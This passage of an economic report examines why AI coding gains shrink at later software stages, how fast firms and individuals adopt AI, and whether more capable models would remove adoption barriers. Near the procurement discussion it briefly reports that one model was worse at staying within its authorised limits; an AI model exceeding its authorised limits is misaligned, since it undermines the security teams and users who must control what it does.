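The researchers explain the declining gains by chaining the formulas above, so that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort that hasn't increased. An elasticity of 0.25 and a share of 75% for the earlier stage fit the autocomplete results best. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, the model predicts gains of about 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages, close to the measured figures. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% in this model, so the observed rise in code has already produced almost all the benefit available from writing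 code faster.

The model has two adjustable numbers and fits five data points, so the close match is only modest support. Other causes probably explain some of the drop, and they differ from stage to stage:

- **From lines to commits.** AI systems often write longer code than people do for the same purpose, so the number of lines exaggerates the initial gain. The researchers accept that this may affect lines and files, but note that it can't explain the drop after commits.
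- **From pull requests to projects.** A developer who does twice as much work on one project still counts as working on one project. A smaller rise here needn't mean that anything is holding up the work.
- **From pull requests to releases.** Someone has to review, combine and test the changes, which is where a human bottleneck is most plausible. But a team that releases software every month can also put more into each release, and a count of releases misses that.

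Publishing more software didn't lead to more use. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. In every store with usage data, the total use of each month's new products over their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

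Demirer and colleagues go too far in arguing that this rules out most ways the extra apps could have benefited users. If the share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% of 40,000 a month to 14% of 100,000, the number of such apps still rose from about 8,400 to 14,000. Some users may have found apps that suited them better, even though total use didn't grow. The data also exclude improvements to existing apps, where an established company would probably use most of its extra code. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users have no more time to find and try them. If users lack the time, faster review wouldn't help.

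### Moving people to the bottleneck

A firm has a reason to invest in its bottleneck. If coders have time to spare and reviewers don't, managers can retrain coders or hire more reviewers. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more resources for the later stages.

Suppose three coders and seven other staff produce one release a week. If coding becomes ten times faster and nobody changes jobs, they still produce one release a week, because the other seven are already fully occupied. If people can move freely between tasks, the same ten produce 1.37 releases a week. Amdahl's law gives the same figure, so it already accounts for moving people. Raising output further takes more staff or faster work at the other steps. Doubling the original output would now take about 15 people instead of 20.

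The company in the pull-request study did put more people on review, but the number of reviewers rose by only half while the number of pull requests tripled. None of the studies cited here tests whether Demirer's advice works. Retraining also takes time, because a good reviewer has to know the existing code.

### Automating review

The best evidence that firms can remove the bottleneck comes from tests of AI review tools. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on past pull requests that contained a known bug. The AI wasn't told that a bug existed, and it succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug. On 1,000 open-source pull requests, the best system found 71.9% of the bugs. The best score with a model released five months earlier was 47.7%.

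The tools also found many bugs that human reviewers had missed. The best system caught 64.2% of the bugs that developers discovered only after merging the code, compared with 79.6% of those that reviewers had caught before the merge. The test can't show whether AI or human reviewers are better overall, because it contains only bugs that people eventually found.

The tools performed much worse on code from a large company, with scores dropping by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project. The test also doesn't count false alarms, which waste developers' time. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. That experiment predates the latest models.

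Automated review also has to improve as volume grows. If a firm merges three times as many changes with the same number of bugs in each, the share of bugs that review misses must fall by at least two-thirds to keep the number of missed bugs from rising.

Scientific journals and conferences face the same problem when they assess papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people, so a second AI reviewer provides much less of an independent check than a second person does.

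The AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Both studies support using AI to supplement human review. The software results make it more plausible that AI will replace human reviewers for simple, low-risk changes.

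### Redesigning the process

A firm can also change which work needs human review. The company that doubled its pull requests eventually let some changes through with only automated review and approval. That eased the queue within months, far faster than the firm-wide redesigns that followed earlier technologies. But the company gained speed partly by giving up human scrutiny, and nobody yet knows how many faults this will cause later or how much engineers' understanding of the code will suffer.

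Existing systems also limit what a firm can redesign. In codebases the company had started since 2022, developers' output rose 44% after they adopted AI. In older codebases, the estimated rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Better tools can move the bottleneck without any deliberate redesign. Supervised agents increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than predicted by the model fitted to autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents' help with later stages, such as summarising changes for reviewers. Releases rose by only 20%, though that is twice the gain from autocomplete.

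### Where a person has to decide

The law does not require a person to read every change to most commercial software, so companies can automate review when they judge the risk acceptable. They have less choice in work where the law requires a person to make a decision or certify a result. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to personally certify their companies' financial reports.

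The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Having a clerk approve every result may not be enough to comply. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Liability can have much the same effect as a direct requirement. American lawyers must sign the documents they file in federal court and answer for their contents. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. AI can draft a brief in minutes, but a careful lawyer still has to check every citation.

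When rules require a person to make a decision, the time that person needs limits how much AI can speed up the process. If the decision takes 5% of the original time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the process can become 20 times as fast. If the person has to repeat enough of the work to take responsibility for it, and that takes 30% of the original time, the process can become at most about 3.3 times as fast.

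## How fast AI is spreading

By 2026, about three in five Americans used generative AI, and about one in four American firms used AI of some kind. But workers used AI for only a small part of the working week, and most executives saw no effect on their firms' productivity. These measures grow at different rates, so a forecast of AI adoption depends on which one is being forecast.

### Two models of adoption

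The economist Zvi Griliches set the pattern for research on adoption with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. He fitted an S-curve to the share of each state's corn land that farmers planted with hybrids:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

F is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, a sets the starting date and b is the slope. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years. Iowa's slope was about 1, so this took its farmers a little over four years. Griliches found that the starting date depended mainly on when seed companies brought out varieties suited to the area. The slope and the ceiling depended mainly on profitability, so farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to the value of an acre.

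Frank Bass modelled why individual buyers adopt in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, 1 − F is the share who have not, and dF/dt is how fast F is growing. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, for example because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much existing adopters raise the rate at which others adopt.

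Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, 3% of eventual buyers adopt per year at the start. The rate rises to 8.5% a year when 20% of them own the product, and is down to 6.7% when 80% do, because few buyers remain. If p is zero, Bass's formula becomes a logistic curve with slope q.

Both models treat the product as fixed, but AI gets better and cheaper as it spreads, which can raise the slope and the ceiling. The ceiling rose even for hybrid corn. Robert Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) found that hybrids eventually covered nearly all corn land, including in states where Griliches had estimated a lower ceiling.

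Griliches also measured adoption by land, so a farmer who tried hybrids on a tenth of his fields counted as a tenth of an adopter. Most AI surveys count a person or firm as a full adopter after a single recent use.

### People who use AI

The share of Americans who say they use generative AI at work or at home reached 62% in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys. Nearly 90% of these users use it every week, but only about a quarter, or roughly 15% of Americans, use it every day. Use at work is lower. Gallup found that 52% of American employees used AI in their jobs in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Another survey that the Stanford lab tracks shows a recent fall in use at work.

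Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, puts "population-level adoption" of generative AI at 53% within three years. This widely quoted figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, so it isn't a worldwide figure. The report also includes a Microsoft estimate that puts American adoption at 28.3% in the second half of 2025. The two figures measure different things, since Microsoft's estimate is based on usage data and the survey relies on what people say.

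Small differences in a question can also change survey results. In polling for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), more than half of American voters said they had used at least one AI tool in the past week. But when asked how often they used AI tools, only 38.9% answered once or twice a week or more.

### Firms that use AI

The best evidence on American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks roughly 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses with employees whether they used AI in the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents that the bureau has changed the wording twice.

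| Period | What the question covers | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| From 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | About 18%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any function | 24.2% |

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the figures for the first wording and the jump to 18%. The first change in wording nearly doubled measured adoption. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

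The second change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the slight fall in the headline figure is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI.

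The bureau also ran a longer set of AI questions from November 2025 to January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises this to 32%, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's averages of six successive surveys show that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

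Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also found that 23% of firms said their workers used AI in their tasks, more than the 18% that had adopted it for a business function. Some of this use is the workers' own idea. In the Epoch AI poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot.

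Other surveys give much higher figures for firms, mostly because they ask different firms:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69% of firms used AI. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. An October revision covering seven countries raised the figure to 78%, according to 24 Chasa.
- The consultancy McKinsey found that 88% of respondents worked for an organisation that used AI in at least one function in 2025, up from 78% in 2024, as Stanford HAI reports.
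- Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses used AI in August 2026, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's own training programme for business owners. Only about 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Official statistics from other rich countries are closer to the census figures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts AI adoption in its member countries at 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of firms with at least 250 workers in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). The census and OECD figures are the right ones for claims about the typical business, but figures weighted by employment are better for claims about the typical employee's workplace.

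Stanford HAI gives McKinsey's figure for the share of organisations using generative AI as 70% in its summary and 79% in its main text. The 70% is almost certainly an error, because McKinsey's survey series, which the review reproduces in a chart, shows 71% for 2024 and 79% for 2025.

Two figures on AI agents also appear to conflict, but they measure different things. In nearly every function covered by the 2025 survey, fewer than 10% of organisations had scaled up agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The 40% covers only large companies, a year later, and counts any company that is scaling agents in at least one function. If a different 4% of companies scaled agents in each of eleven functions, 44% would have scaled them somewhere.

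### How much they use it

Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024, according to estimates by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. At that pace, the share doubles about every 19 months. Executives may use it less than their staff. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

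Records from AI companies show much faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. The amount of text that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex generated for these customers, measured in tokens, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted by June 2025, it rose about fourfold. So for every token generated in June, six more were generated in March, and new customers accounted for only about half of those.

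A fourfold rise in nine months is a doubling every four and a half months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon. But tokens are a poor measure of work. Newer models write more for each request, and Epoch AI found that people spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025, only 6% more than in March. The two sources cover different users, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the volume of text can multiply while the time people spend using AI hardly changes.

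The enterprise study's sample is also selective, because it covers only paying customers of one company. It can show how use deepens among organisations that chose the product, but not how deeply a typical firm uses AI. Several of its authors work for that company, and the other two were its paid contractors.

Light and heavy users of generative AI differ widely in how much they value it, and a minority of users account for most of the value. In a survey of 2,000 people that Stanford HAI describes, American users would have needed to be paid an average of $125 to give it up for a month, but the median was only $11.40.

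### Effects on output and profits

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In the October revision, executives estimated that AI had raised yearly productivity growth by about 0.2%, according to 24 Chasa. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of answers in the census supplement indicated no change in employment because of AI, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

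Experiments on single tasks find larger gains. Stanford HAI cites improvements of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Gains of this size can still have small effects on a whole firm. If AI makes people 25% more productive in the 5.7% of hours when they use it, total output rises by 1.4%. Any loss at later stages, such as between writing code and releasing software, reduces this gain further.

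Reported effects on profit are modest too. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had improved profitability, 36% saw no effect and 26% didn't know. In the 2026 survey, 37% reported some effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown over the year, although more large companies were expanding their use of AI agents. These are managers' opinions rather than audited accounts, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

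Companies that sell AI report very rapid revenue growth over the same period. OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing 4.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI put it at about $25 billion by early 2026, and Anthropic's at about $19 billion. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic above $65 billion by the end of July. All these figures are unaudited and come from company statements or press reports.

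AI companies' revenue can grow fast while their customers' profits stay flat. Customers start paying for a subscription right away but may need years to reorganise before it pays off. Competition can also force them to pass the gains on to their own customers. And the sums are still small, with the two latest revenue figures totalling about $105 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach 1% in about two more years.

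Revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be worth its price, but it can't show whether they are right. It also reflects how heavily they use AI, which a yes-or-no survey doesn't measure.

### Extrapolating from the census survey

By the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's account of the census data, the share of firms using AI in any function rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI and adoption follows a logistic curve, the quantity ln(F / (1 − F)) rises by the same amount every year. It went from −1.516 to −1.266 in eight months, so the slope is

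b = 0.250 / 0.667 = 0.38 per year

The log-odds of adoption reach 0 at 50% adoption, 1.266 / 0.376 = 3.4 years after July 2026. They reach 2.197 at 90% adoption, 9.2 years after July 2026. On this curve, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029 and nine in ten by 2035.

Two points can't determine a logistic curve, because its starting date, slope and ceiling are all unknown. The calculation assumes a ceiling of 100%. A curve with a ceiling of 40% passes through the same two points but reaches only 36% by late 2029 and never gets to 50%. For October 2026, the curve with the 100% ceiling gives 23.7% and the one with the 40% ceiling gives 23.5%, so several more months of data would barely help distinguish them.

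Rounding alone could make the date for 50% adoption about nine months earlier or more than a year later. The survey has also had low response rates. Only about 16% of firms answered when the bureau first added AI questions, and firms that answer may differ from those that don't.

Newer data point to slightly faster growth. The last result before the name change, from early October 2026, was 24.6%, and using it instead of the July figure brings the projected date for 50% adoption forward to mid-2029. The older, narrower question can serve as a rough check. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption by that measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 6% to 10%. The table also includes the OECD's projection that about 45% of firms in its member countries will use AI by 2030.

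| Data used | Slope per year | 50% of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 | 0.38 | Late 2029 | 2035 |
| The same, if the true figures were 18.5% and 21.5% | 0.28 | Early 2031 | 2038 |
| The same, if they were 17.5% and 22.5% | 0.47 | Early 2029 | 2033 |
| 18% in November 2025, 24.6% in October 2026 | 0.43 | Mid-2029 | 2034 |
| Older question, year to September 2025 | 0.56 | Mid-2029 | 2033 |
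| OECD countries, 20.3% in 2025, 45% in 2030 | 0.23 | 2031 | About 2040 |

The choice of firms can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, published in July 2025, fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. Nearly 40% of businesses were then paying for AI by this measure, and the curve reached about 80% by 2028, compared with 2032 for the updated census curve. Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters.

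Firms' plans can also be used to forecast adoption. In early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following year firms slightly underestimated their use. In surveys from December to early May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but the share using it in October was already above that range.

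The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks executives at firms in seven countries, and a net 4% of those firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. Most of the firms already use it, so further growth among them has to come mainly from heavier use, which none of these curves measures.

### Computers, the internet and electricity

Measured by number of users, generative AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone about six, according to Epoch AI. Newer technologies have tended to spread faster, and if that trend held, a technology introduced in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 12 to reach half. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six more months to reach 30%.

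Stanford HAI counts from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. This favours AI slightly, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, but adding two years doesn't change the overall picture.

Comparing use at work avoids mixing households with individuals. The share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington. By Gallup's figures, AI use at work rose by a similar amount in about three years instead of thirteen.

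In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore cost and intensity of use. A personal computer was a large purchase, while anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot for free. They also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The evidence supports the objection about cost. About 6 million of ChatGPT's 110 million users paid for it in January 2024, and 20 million of 500 million in April 2025, so the paying share fell from 5.5% to 4%. Griliches's farmers had to buy new seed every year, so their purchases showed that they expected a gain. Using a free product is much weaker evidence of that. But a low price is also a reason for AI to spread faster than computers did. The objection therefore limits what the comparison implies about AI's value, but the faster spread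 is real.

Intensity of use is harder to compare, because data on the hours people spent working on early computers are scarce. If the quarter of workers who had computers in 1984 used them for a quarter of their working time, computers would have taken up about 6% of all working hours, roughly the same share as generative AI in August 2025. On that assumption, AI was used about as intensively after three years as computers were three years after the IBM PC came out. But firms had been using larger computers for decades by then, which again makes AI's start look faster.

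The fact that three in five people use AI therefore doesn't prove that it is changing work faster than computers did. But the objection doesn't show that AI is spreading slowly, since the hours people spent working with AI were also growing quickly when Bick and his co-authors last measured them.

### Differences between sectors and countries

AI has spread much further in software than in other work. In technology companies, 58% of McKinsey's respondents reported using AI in software engineering, and 24% had scaled up agents there, while agents were rare in most other industries. Computing and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of the use of Anthropic's Claude throughout 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

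In the census supplement, 50% to 60% of very large American firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Kommersant reports that adoption remains low across the OECD countries in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants. In 2025, American employers asked for AI skills in 13.2% of job advertisements in the information sector, compared with 1.3% in transport and warehousing.

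Workers' own use of AI differs less than firms' use does. In Epoch AI's poll, among people who had used AI in the past week, 34.6% of office workers and 25.8% of manual workers who didn't deal with customers had used it for work. Some of the gap between sectors therefore comes from what firms have organised rather than what individuals are willing to try.

AI use varies even more between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A sector's average in one rich country is therefore a poor guide to how far AI has spread in that sector worldwide.

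In health care, adoption depends heavily on the task. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of doctors said they used AI in their practice, up from 38% a year earlier. The most common uses were paperwork, such as visit notes and care plans, and only about 12% of doctors used it to help with diagnosis. Errors in a visit note are easier to fix than a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor may not discover until it has harmed the patient.

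## Whether more capable AI would remove the limits on adoption

A more capable AI system could do much of the work that now slows adoption, such as connecting old software and learning how a firm operates. But it couldn't grant itself a licence, speed up a trial that has to wait for patients to fall ill, or build a power station. Forecasts of the delay between capability and economic effect range from a year or two to several decades, depending largely on which limits the forecaster thinks matter more.

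### Three explanations for slow adoption

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Where errors could do serious harm, developers can expand an application's use only gradually, which limits how fast they learn from it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Much of the knowledge within an organisation is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this gradual expansion in each sector, or even in each organisation.

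Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of long delays their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one possible reason, but the newer methods may also have been little better. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how American families would fare, the best complex models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

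Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a much shorter delay. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described both the capability of AI models and their spread through the economy as fast exponentials. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". His hunch was that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and that revenue in the trillions of dollars might follow a year or two later, or possibly as many as five.

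Anthropic's purchases of computing power reflect Amodei's uncertainty about that delay. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching an annual rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026. At the same pace, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a developer has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and Amodei said that if Anthropic planned for $1 trillion and received $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. But the annual rate reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July, when tenfold growth would have brought it to about $38 billion.

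Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He argued that firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm could copy one that had already proved itself. If firms still don't use AI for most work, he concluded, AI must lack something that employees have. In June, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), he had similarly denied that large companies hold back from using AI because their managers are "too stodgy".

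Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that people are valuable because an employer doesn't have to build a training programme for every small task specific to one laboratory.

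Amodei and Patel agreed on more in the interview than their slogans suggest. Amodei agreed that current models fall well short of his "geniuses", and Patel accepted that diffusion would slow things down slightly. They disagreed mainly about learning on the job. Amodei said a coding model can pick up much of what a new programmer learns by reading the existing code, and that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens of text. Patel answered that code is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is already written down. Amodei saw a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two, while Patel's essay had allowed another five to ten years for models to learn as well as humans do.

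In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later date includes economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap therefore can't measure the delay between capability and adoption. It more likely shows that people answer differently when a question mentions jobs instead of tasks.

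### Whether hiring is a fair comparison

New employees also face unwritten rules, unfamiliar software and sceptical colleagues, and most overcome them within months, so Patel's comparison fits these obstacles well. It fits less well when a worker needs permission to do the job. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately, but a surgeon trained abroad, however skilled, usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before practising independently in the United States.

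Patel also argued from AI revenue, which he put at roughly 10,000 times lower than it would be if AI could do the work of people. That overstates the gap, since his figure for total wages, about $50 trillion a year, is less than 500 times the latest combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $105 billion. Revenue also understates the work AI does if AI is cheaper than labour. If AI did each task for a tenth of the wage, the gap in work would be nearer 50-fold.

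Even so, procurement and bureaucracy can't easily explain a gap of that size. Freelancers and small business owners need nobody's approval to use AI, and they haven't handed most of their work over to it either.

### AI that fits itself into a firm

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI would soon overcome such obstacles itself. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had started five minutes earlier and hadn't read any of the company's documents. He expected developers to solve this "onboarding problem", perhaps by giving models much more text to read at once. He also expected them to teach models to work on a project for weeks and to use a computer as a person does. He thought the result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that a firm could take on without redesigning its work.

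On this view, adoption would be slow at first and then sudden. Less capable systems take a lot of effort to integrate, and Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker might arrive before firms had finished integrating them. He called the resulting jump in economic value a "sonic boom".

It can make sense for a firm to wait in that case. Suppose integrating an AI system costs $2 million, takes a year and then saves $1 million a year until a drop-in worker makes it obsolete. If the drop-in worker arrives in four years, the firm saves $3 million and should go ahead. If it arrives in two years, the firm saves only $1 million and should wait. Slow adoption today could therefore come before a rapid change that a curve fitted to past adoption would miss.

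Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true. Agents can now use computers and complete some tasks that take people a working day or more. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he still named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment.

Onboarding also depends on access. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reviews studies that found limits in both the models, such as unpredictable output and too little context, and the organisations, such as old systems and confidentiality. A more capable agent could work out how an old system operates, but it couldn't learn from confidential files it isn't allowed to read.

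Automating AI research also might not quickly supply every skill that AI lacks. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* cites Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each simulation to correct a single failure in a leading model. At that pace, covering ten unusual tasks at each of a million firms would take about 200,000 years of engineering work. AI could probably do much of the programming, but training also needs a way to score the results, and managers often can't specify exactly what good work looks like. Automated research would therefore speed up adoption far more if it produced a general way for AI to learn on the job.

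### What a better model would change

In a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics by arguing that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. This is too sweeping, because a better model would greatly weaken some barriers.

| Limit on adoption | What a more capable model could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Write and test the connections | Someone has to grant access |
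| Unwritten knowledge | Question staff and learn from corrections | Staff may not want to share what they know |
| Staff training | Understand vaguer instructions | People have to learn when to trust the results |
| Procurement and security | Prepare the paperwork | Someone has to answer for the decision |
| Liability and licences | Build a better safety record | Legislators or regulators have to change the rules |
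| Clinical trials | Suggest better treatments to test | Researchers have to wait for results in patients |
| Construction | Improve designs and schedules | Builders need materials, labour and permits |

Amodei illustrated the procurement problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can set it up easily, but large companies adopt it many months after startups do. Legal and security staff must approve it, executives must justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers must plan its rollout to 3,000 developers.

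Suppose approval takes five months, and integration and training take seven. An AI system that did the integration and training instantly would cut the total from twelve months to five, but further improvement would save no more time unless approval also got faster. A more valuable product can speed up approval by giving executives a reason to hurry. Amodei said many companies were taking shortcuts in their usual procurement process to get Claude Code. Greater capability can also slow approval. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within its authorised limits, which a security team would check.

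Some organisations adopt AI slowly on purpose. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), eight participants described inertia that was partly a way to manage risk, and memories of failed digital projects reinforced it. A more reliable model would reduce some of that caution. But participants also asked whether using AI was compatible with values such as neutrality and independence, a question that better performance doesn't settle.

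Amodei's second example was the Covid-19 vaccine, which by his account took a year and a half to reach everyone. Moderna settled on a design about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. A perfect AI designer starting from the same genome would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

A better vaccine wouldn't have shortened the main trials much either. Pfizer and BioNTech's final analysis counted 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo. The researchers had to wait for people in the placebo group to fall ill, so the length of the trial depended mostly on how fast the virus spread. After that, trust became a limit. Every American adult could get a free vaccine by late April 2021, but about a quarter were still not fully vaccinated at the end of the year.

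The vaccine is also evidence that institutional delays can be shortened. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop. Governments paid for production before the results were in, and companies ran stages of testing in parallel. This supports Amodei's view that institutions can move much faster when the benefit is large and obvious. But that was a single emergency, and regulators couldn't give hundreds of AI-designed drugs the same priority at once.

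### New firms instead of changed ones

AI can spread even if slow firms don't change, as long as faster ones replace them. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts analyzing the normal-technology essay, suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that disregard rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete the rest. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to undo, so it avoids the losses that come from changing one practice at a time.

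American retail offers a precedent. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that almost all of the industry's growth in labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones. But many of the new shops belonged to large existing chains, and the change took about a decade.

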